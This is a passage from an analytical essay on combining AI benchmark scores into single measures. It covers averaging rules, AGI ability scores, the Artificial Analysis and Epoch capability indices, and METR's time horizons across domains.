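| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.30 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 |

The arithmetic mean is correct if the outputs add up. A company that needs equal numbers of four kinds of document can use 70% of what the model writes, and failures on one kind do not affect the others. If the documents differ in value, the mean should be weighted by value.

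If the four tasks are all necessary steps in one process, the chance of finishing can't be higher than the minimum, 0.10. If failures are independent, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.073. Raising one of the 0.9s to 1.0 then increases it only to 0.081, while raising the 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it. Either change raises the arithmetic mean to 0.725.

If the tasks are alternative routes to the same goal, the one with the highest success rate matters most. A criminal who can get into a computer system by any of four methods will choose one that works 90% of the time, so it matters little that another usually fails. If the criminal can try all four and the failures are independent, at least one will succeed more than 99.9% of the time. An average of 0.70 therefore makes the model look much safer than it is.

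Most real processes combine necessary steps with alternatives. Suppose a break-in requires three steps, and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. The model succeeds at a fourth task only 10% of the time. If that task is just another way to do one of the three steps, the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If it is a fourth necessary step, the chance is about 7%. The overall chance differs by a factor of ten even though the four success rates are the same, so a risk assessor needs to know how the tasks combine before averaging their success rates.

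People can also remove a bottleneck. If a person can reliably do the fourth step, the chance goes back up to 0.73. The weakest task is therefore a good guide to what a model can do alone, but a poor guide to how much it can help someone already competent at that task. For similar reasons, Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to make AI more useful as an assistant well before it replaces whole jobs.

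The Remote Labor Index uses two of these rules at once. Within a project, one serious flaw is enough for rejection. Evaluators rejected working web games with amateurish graphics and a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Across projects, the benchmark counts successes, since one client's rejection doesn't affect another's order. Gradual improvement on every project may barely change the automation rate at first, then raise it sharply as more projects lose their last serious flaw.

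### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has led to a dispute about how to weight and average abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on cognitive tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points out of 100.

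| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth. Their Q describes the human mind rather than the economy, and they say the score doesn't directly predict automation.

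Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage would earn 9 points for speed but could not retain anything new from one session to the next. Reynolds doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati instead calculates the power mean for every value of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than in the table above.

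The two measures differ in their rate of progress as well as their level. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the arithmetic mean gained 31 points and Fourati's measure 17, but the arithmetic mean about doubled while Fourati's measure more than tripled. A forecaster who projected each measure forward at its past percentage growth rate would therefore expect faster progress on Fourati's stricter measure.

Fourati's argument is strongest for abilities that depend on each other. A system that can't store new memories will probably struggle to learn a job over several months, however well it does mathematics. But some abilities have substitutes. Reynolds notes that current models make up for missing memory by taking very long inputs or looking things up in external files. Reynolds regards this as faking memory, but a good substitute would be enough for many practical tasks.

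The stricter averages also depend on some rather arbitrary choices. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of the human level. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing zeros with 1% of the human level would give about 39%. Probably no memory test could distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth. The choice also affects Fourati's final score, because the harmonic mean and similar averages stay near zero if any one ability is near zero.

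The score also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% on reasoning because it does well at deduction, planning and understanding other people's thoughts, does half as well at induction, and scores zero on adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to these five skills, the 70% falls to 19%. Almost any ability contains some narrow skill that a model lacks, so someone who keeps dividing will eventually find a zero and push the geometric mean down.

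As evidence for the new measure, Fourati notes that it gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, which is closer than 58% to the model's scores of about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. GPT-4's 7% on the new measure is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, another reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because the comparison uses a different benchmark for each model and there is no reason a percentage on a puzzle test should equal a percentage of general intelligence. Fourati concedes that any such score depends on which benchmarks it includes.

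The choice of average doesn't affect the definition itself, because under every power mean a system gets 100% if it scores 100% on all ten abilities and less if it falls short on any of them. The choice matters only when people use the score to judge how close a system is to AGI. A system with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would score 90% by the arithmetic mean and about 25% by Fourati's geometric mean. How close it is to AGI depends on how hard long-term memory storage is to add, which neither average measures.

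The theory of intelligence doesn't determine the weights either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the list of abilities comes from established psychology, but the weights and the method of combining the abilities remain discretionary. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory as Hendrycks and colleagues, but gives half the weight to a single domain of sensory and motor ability. Hendrycks and colleagues test sight and hearing, but deliberately leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch. A system that scored 100% under their scheme but could not move or feel touch might score as little as 50% under the other.

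## Indices that place every model on one scale

A capability index combines many benchmark results into one score per model. People use these scores to say which model is best, how far apart two models are, and whether AI is improving faster than before. Some indices are weighted sums of benchmark scores, with hand-chosen weights. Others are fitted scales, which come from estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together.

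### Adding up benchmark scores

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted sum that runs from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 under version 4.1.1 and 53 under version 4.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 under version 4.1, in June 2026, and 50 under version 4.3. Both scores fell because the index's tests had changed.

Version 4.1.1 changed only how some answers were graded and checked, so most models moved by less than a point. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) made larger changes in version 4.2. It added AA-Briefcase, which gives agents tasks from long office projects, and GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, because the best models had saturated it. GDP.pdf is much harder than GPQA Diamond. Astra met every criterion on only 33.2% of the GDP.pdf tasks, which earns it 3.3 of the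 10 points available. A model with that score would lose nearly 6 points if GDP.pdf replaced an equally weighted test on which it scored 90%.

For version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows. In June, Artificial Analysis gave 20% of the weight to its own version of GDPval, 16% to Terminal-Bench and 14% to τ³-Banking, so these three tests made up half the index. By version 4.3, GDPval and Terminal-Bench had 10% each.

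There were good reasons for these changes. A test that every strong model passes can't separate them, and developers find it harder to optimise for private tests, whose share of the index rose from 20% to 45%. But the changes also widened Astra's lead over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 4 points under version 4.2 to 6 points under version 4.3 (53 to 47). Rounding makes the exact difference uncertain, but Astra's 19.2-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone contributes 1.9 points to the gap. OpenAI's latest improvement, as measured by the index, therefore grew by about half in a few days, although neither model had changed.

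An index also depends on how each test is scored. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit unless the agent breaks a rule. With partial credit, Astra scores 68.5% and xAI's Grok 4.6 scores 66.7%, a gap of 1.8 points. If only fully completed workflows count, Astra scores 41.6% and the next model Artificial Analysis mentions, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 32.1%, a gap of 9.5 points.

Artificial Analysis must also decide how to rescale AA-Briefcase results, because much of the test's score comes from comparing pairs of submissions. The result is an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which has no natural maximum. In the current version of the index, 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the test score and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index, half of what it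 would add if the divisor were 1,000.

Version 5.0.1 gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they don't correspond to wages, requests or any particular risk. They may still be good enough for choosing between models released in the same month. A more basic problem with using a weighted sum to track a trend over several years is that every model needs a score on every test, and few people run old models on new tests.

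### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem. It uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The method assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to HumanEval. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

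Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, but one has a difficulty of 2 and the other 3. A model that scores 73% on the easier benchmark has a capability of 2.5, because σ(2 × 0.5) is 0.73. A model that scores 27% on the harder one also has a capability of 2.5, even though it took a different test.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the method estimates them together with the slopes and capabilities. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The calculation starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores plus a small penalty for extreme values.

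The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or units. The predictions would stay the same if 5 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if they were all doubled and the slopes halved. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from 1,324 scores.

Epoch AI rescales the results for the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch describes the scale as linear, meaning a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110.

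How much capability a rise in score represents depends on the shape of the curve linking the two. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 55% on a benchmark takes 0.20 units of capability, and going from 90% to 95% takes 0.75. The researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two steps are equal. It fitted about equally well, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that a model explains) of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-curve. The data therefore can't show which steps in capability are the same size. The broad upward trend would probably look similar with either curve, but a claim that one release was twice as big an advance as another may not hold with both.

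### The case for one number

Benchmarks that seem to test different abilities tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same pattern with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. The first component captures about half of the variation. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model with a high value is good at science questions, coding, maths and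 games.

Half is a large share for one component across so many benchmarks, though the method may slightly inflate that figure. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more regular than they are.

The index can also predict results from outside its own data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the others, where R² was 0.85. The median was 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, although it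 tests software repair and METR's tasks are mostly software work.

The trend doesn't depend much on any one benchmark. When the researchers repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether developers had inflated the index by optimising for well-known tests. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on benchmarks they don't, and the difference was not statistically significant.

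This is good evidence that the index summarises existing scores well. It is weaker evidence that models have a single ability, because most of it compares models from different years. Four invented models show why this matters:

| Model | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 10 | 12 |
| Old model B | 12 | 10 |
| New model A | 80 | 82 |
| New model B | 82 | 80 |

In an example with two models from each of two generations, the model that is better at maths is worse at writing within each generation. Across all four models, the rank correlation is 0.6, but the ordinary correlation is above 0.99 because the gap between generations is much larger than the gaps within them. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with its own figures. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The R² of 0.85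 between the index and the time horizon is also higher because both have risen over the years.

The test on random subsets shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks, but not that it would be the same for a different kind of work. The researchers acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning, and a random half of it would lean the same way.

### Where one number fits badly

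The second principal component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", is smaller and only borderline significant, but it is easy to interpret. Its largest positive weights are on The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment, which all test agents. Its negative weights are on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 is at the opposite end.

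The fitted scale's errors show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Most other benchmarks with plenty of data fit better, with an average R² of 0.81 for those with more than 40 scores.

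These errors are systematic, so testing more models on more unrelated benchmarks won't correct them. For example, a forecaster who wants to know how quickly AI will take over software repair could estimate the leading model's score from its index. If that model is a Claude, the forecast will probably be too low.

Epoch AI partly addresses the problem by publishing separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model that scores 160 for maths and 155 overall does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low general index even if it is very capable in its own field.

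### How far one skill moves the index

A fitted scale has implicit weights, even though nobody chooses them. Suppose a model scores 50% on ten benchmarks, each with a slope of 1. A new scaffold then raises its capability by 1 unit on agentic tasks only, so its score on each agentic benchmark rises to 73%. The ten scores now imply different capabilities, and the new index is a compromise between them. It rises by about 0.2 if two of the benchmarks are agentic and by about 0.5 if five are.

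The difference grows when someone translates the index into other terms. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, and in three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times the training compute added an average of about 0.39 units. At those rates, the same scaffold looks like this:

| Agentic benchmarks | Rise in the index | Equivalent progress | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
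| 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 4 months | 3 times |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 11 months | 20 times |

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) calculated from an index therefore has the same problem as an average of separate CEGs. The conversion from index units to compute is also very rough, because ten times the compute corresponded to a gain of about 0.28 to 0.46 units, depending on the Llama family.

For small changes, a benchmark's influence on a model's index is proportional to the square of how steep its curve is at that model's level. If the two agentic benchmarks were twice as steep as the other eight, each would count four times as much, and the two together would have as much influence as the other eight combined. A small gain on those two alone would move the index by half the size of the gain. A benchmark on which the model already scores 95% has only about 4% of the influence it would have at 50%, because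 its curve is nearly flat there.

The index gives most weight to the tests that separate current models. This makes sense for measuring ability, since a test that every model passes does little to show which model is better. But the weights change as models improve. An old reading test loses weight as scores approach 100%, and a new coding test gains weight, even though people may still use AI far more for reading than for coding.

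The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. MMLU has about 16,000 questions but counts as one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. If the developers of the two agentic benchmarks in the example had each published their test in two halves, four of twelve benchmarks would be agentic, and the scaffold would raise the index by about 0.33 instead of 0.2. Using results for individual questions would help, but many benchmark developers don't publish them.

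### Did progress speed up in 2024?

People often cite such an index as evidence that AI progress has accelerated. One study tested this by fitting two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time. The best fit had them meet in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. The threshold for detecting an acceleration had been set at a doubling, so the result just missed it.

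They also tested the method on simulated data. When they built in a doubling of speed that affected all models, the method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they built in no acceleration, the method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose 20 of 100 simulated histories contain a real acceleration and the method finds every one. It would also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so most of its detections would be wrong. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study, which seems right.

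The simulations probably understate the problem because they assume that one number describes each model, so they can't show what happens when the mix of tested skills changes. That mix did change at about the time in question. Of the benchmarks the paper lists, 17 appeared before 2024 and 22 in April 2024 or later, with none in between. Many of the newer ones test maths, coding or agents, where reasoning models have gained most.

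A change in the mix of benchmarks would not distort the index if all skills improved at the same rate, because the calculation adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Suppose instead that general progress continued at 0.35 units a year after April 2024, and that reasoning training added another 0.7 a year on maths and coding only. If maths and coding had half of the weight, the index would rise by 0.70 a year, twice as fast as before. With a fifth of the weight, it would rise by 0.49 a year, 1.4 times as fast as before.

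The acceleration in the index may still be real. METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. But METR's tasks are also mostly software work, so this is better evidence about coding and similar skills than about AI in general.

There is little sign of another acceleration since then. Epoch AI's figures to September 2026 show the leading score rising by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, with GPT-6 Astra at 167. But the index can rise steadily while some skills speed up and others slow down. If agentic tasks had a fifth of the weight and their improvement went from 14 points a year to 28, while everything else slowed to 10.5, the index would still rise by 14 a year. It would not show the change in agentic tasks, which would matter to a risk assessor worried about autonomous hacking.

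### Four abilities instead of one

One response is to use more than one number. In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch's method to four abilities and added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale cannot fit both groups.

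In the four-axis model, each benchmark has a separate weight for each ability, and the weighted abilities determine the expected score, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers based the names of the four axes on the benchmarks that depended on each one most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering (older tests that most models now pass).

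When predicting each score from all the others, the four-axis model scored about 1,000 points higher than a one-axis version on a measure of predictive accuracy, with a margin of error of 33. This is strong evidence that one number leaves out real differences between test-takers, though some of the improvement probably comes from including people, who differ from models more than models differ from each other.

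The data are sparse for such a complicated model. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without additional assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members. They also assumed that each new release in a family, such as the Claude Opus line, was better than the last unless the scores showed otherwise. All ten runs agreed on the axes only when both assumptions were included.

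Even then, the ten runs produced two solutions that explained the scores equally well. Four runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six, mainly on the agentic axis. The best AI models have probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence according to the six majority runs, but not according to the other four.

Assuming that newer models are better is a reasonable way to fill gaps in the data, but it is a problem for judging whether progress is even. No frontier models have taken the tests that best define legacy question answering, so their estimated scores on that axis come from this assumption. The researchers therefore left the axis out of their forecasts. The axes with plenty of recent results are more useful. A forecaster interested in office agents can follow the agentic axis alone, without deciding how much weight to give puzzles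 relative to science questions.

### Why scores have risen together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, models have a single underlying ability, and developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would rise together in either case.

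Past systems resemble each explanation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict internet text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence. If one kind of training improved everything, they would have less reason to pay for other kinds, although they might buy specialised data even if it also helped elsewhere.

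One possible test of a general index is to find an unusual task that no developer has prepared for and see whether scores on it follow the index. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

Model size is another reason scores rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied a standard method for finding hidden abilities to results from a public leaderboard of language models. The method produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be mostly a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at most tasks, so scores on different tasks correlate even if the skills involved are largely unrelated. Similarly, height and arithmetic skill correlate among schoolchildren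 because both increase with age.

Kearns then built a model in which size affects several separate abilities, which affect the scores. The model predicted results on new benchmarks better than a method that first reduces the existing scores to a few components. This suggests that separate abilities remain useful for prediction after accounting for size.

Enhancements often change models in new ways, so past correlations between benchmarks are a poor guide to their effects. Suppose that every generation of larger models gains 10 points on both trivia and translation, so the two benchmarks correlate almost perfectly. The latest model then gets a web browser, which adds 30 points on trivia and nothing on translation. The past correlation accurately described the effect of making models larger, but it doesn't apply to adding a browser. The browser also raises the model's index, so a translation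 score predicted from the new index will be too high.

The data behind the index probably also hide this kind of unevenness. The researchers preferred models not heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, and they left out the many agent scaffolds built for SWE-bench Verified. Leaving out the scaffolds was sensible, because one with a score on only a single benchmark would have had a misleading index value, but it also removed many cases in which an enhancement raised one score and left the others unchanged.

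## Time horizons in different domains

A score on a capability index is meaningful only in comparison with other scores on the same index. METR's 50% time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task, which probably explains much of its popularity. A two-hour horizon is an average over the tasks METR chose, though it can be mistaken for a claim about any two hours of work. When METR estimated horizons in other domains for models of the same period, the estimates ranged from a few minutes to more than three hours.

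### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals to attempt the task, usually about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Marcus describes one of the longer tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph*: writing code that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without duplicating any. The full instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

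An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The average slope in METR's original data was about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.8. With that slope, an agent with a horizon of 100 minutes should complete 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less.

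Many of the tasks are variations on each other, and agents tend to pass or fail them together. METR groups these into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task on its own, instead of 16 times as much. This stops a few large families from dominating the result, but the weights still don't reflect how common each kind of work is or how much it contributes to a risk.

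Tasks of the same length can also differ a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If METR had happened to include more tasks like the ones GPT-5 always succeeded at, the model's horizon would have been longer.

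Nguyen and Fithian (2026) make this dependence explicit in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They define an agent's success at length t as its expected success on tasks of that length drawn from a distribution D, and the horizon as the length at which this equals 50%. Someone has to choose D, which has the same role as Q in the definition of generality by Dhar and colleagues.

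Choosing a different domain can completely change the estimated time horizon. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) cites Tamay Besiroglu, who applied similar reasoning to chess and estimated that AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to human time was speculative, but even an accurate estimate would have shown little about how well AI could do office work.

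### The same method in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether the organization's results were peculiar to software. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. It applied the same curve with an added allowance for guessing, since random guessing gets about 25% on questions with four options.

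The researchers fitted the curve differently depending on how detailed a benchmark's results were. Where results were available for individual tasks, or at least for easy, medium and hard groups, they estimated both the horizon and the slope by finding the values that best explained the results. They left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models on it had slopes below 0.25, because slopes that low mean longer tasks were hardly any harder than shorter ones.

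Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine two unknowns. For these, the researchers assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks that take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes. This is how the estimated horizon depends on the assumed slope:

| Overall score | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 1.2 |
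|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 95% | 950 minutes | 230 minutes |

The assumption matters little at 60%, but at 95% it changes the answer by a factor of four, and both answers are far beyond the longest task. METR had this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut greatly exaggerated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high overall score. On METR's own suite, where the researchers could compare the two methods, the shortcut's estimates were always within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

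The human times were often rough too. For MATH, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews, about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. For the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the researchers averaged two experts' time annotations. Where people often failed, the researchers lengthened the times to account for the failed attempts. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, people succeeded 72% of the time, so a two-minute task counted as 2.8 minutes.

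These were the main results, for the best models of around early 2025:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Calculated differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

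METR's software results were fairly typical of technical and academic benchmarks. Progress was at least exponential in every domain where the researchers could measure a trend. Because the data were rough, the agreement among the technical and academic benchmarks is better evidence than any single benchmark's result.

Computer use was about two years behind. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it examined, so agents may often have chosen the right action but clicked in the wrong place. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot.

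For self-driving, the researchers used Tesla owners' reports of how far the car drove before the human had to take over, and converted the distances into minutes. If the car drives for an average of 60 minutes between failures and is equally likely to fail at any moment, it has a 50% chance of failing within 42 minutes. The slow trend may be specific to Tesla. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo had not published suitable data.

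Time horizons probably vary even more outside these benchmarks. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend mostly on skills the study didn't cover. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to acquire, which would make rapid progress look more widespread than it is.

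### What a pooled horizon would describe

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for computer use, with a slope of 0.6 in both domains. A benchmark with equal numbers of programming and computer-use tasks at every length would give it a pooled horizon of about 14 minutes, the geometric mean of 100 and 2. On 14-minute tasks, the agent would complete 84% of the programming tasks and 16% of the computer-use tasks. The average is 50%, but a forecast of 50% would be off by 34 percentage points in each domain.

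The pooled horizon also depends on the mix of tasks. It would be 59 minutes if programming made up 80% of the tasks and 3.4 minutes if programming made up 20%.

The trend could still be informative. If both horizons double every four months, the pooled horizon does too, whatever the mix of tasks. Computer use would then trail programming by almost two years, because a horizon has to double 5.6 times to grow from 2 minutes to 100. A forecaster would need to know the size of the gap, but could use the same growth rate for both domains.

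This no longer works if the domains improve at different rates. Suppose the programming horizon doubles every four months, but the other doubles every 20 months, as in the Tesla data. The slower domain would then take more than nine years to get from 2 minutes to 100. With equal weights, the pooled horizon would double about every seven months, which is too slow for programming and much too fast for the other domain. After two years, the programming horizon would be about 1,400 times as long as the other, up from 50 times.

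Replying to Ho's article, Kwa agreed that horizons vary greatly between domains, so the important disagreement is about growth rates. A commenter expected slower progress on benchmarks that track economic output more closely, while Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates. METR's study mostly supports Kwa, except in self-driving. However, OSWorld was the only short-horizon benchmark that METR considered informative about whether lagging domains catch up.

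### Where longer does not mean harder

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI. METR found that this was barely true of questions about videos when it measured task length by video length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. This does not show that Gemini could do two days of video work, because the benchmark only asked short questions.

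One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR therefore tested GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed to answer the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. Most questions probably require finding a few moments in the video, and the number of moments doesn't grow much with length. A person can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor estimate even of how long a person would take to answer.

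On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price the client had paid also had no significant correlation with the success rate of OpenAI's o1. METR had expected price to be a reasonable proxy for hours of work, and in January 2026 a main author on its original paper still didn't know why it wasn't. A "$500 horizon" would be of little use if a model is as likely to complete a $1,000 job as a $100 one.

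Even real human completion times can be a poor guide to how hard tasks are for models. On GPQA Diamond, weaker models did worse on questions that took experts longer, but the relationship faded as scores approached the maximum. A very good model's remaining errors may have little to do with how long a question takes. On LiveCodeBench, difficulty rose much more steeply with human time than it did on METR's suite. For the slopes to match, the hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, but Kwa estimated that they took five times as long. The hard problems were presumably harder in ways that had little to do with time.

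*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating missing human times from the results of AI models. It uses those results to estimate each task's difficulty, then converts difficulty into minutes using tasks with known human times. This would make it much cheaper to add new domains. However, the conversion is less accurate in domains where difficulty is less closely related to time. Models do about equally well on questions about short and long videos, so a conversion based on software tasks would assign similar times to both.

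### A new suite and a new trend

METR changed its own suite in January 2026. For Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228 instead of 170. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then calculated new horizons for 14 models, including these:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
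| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

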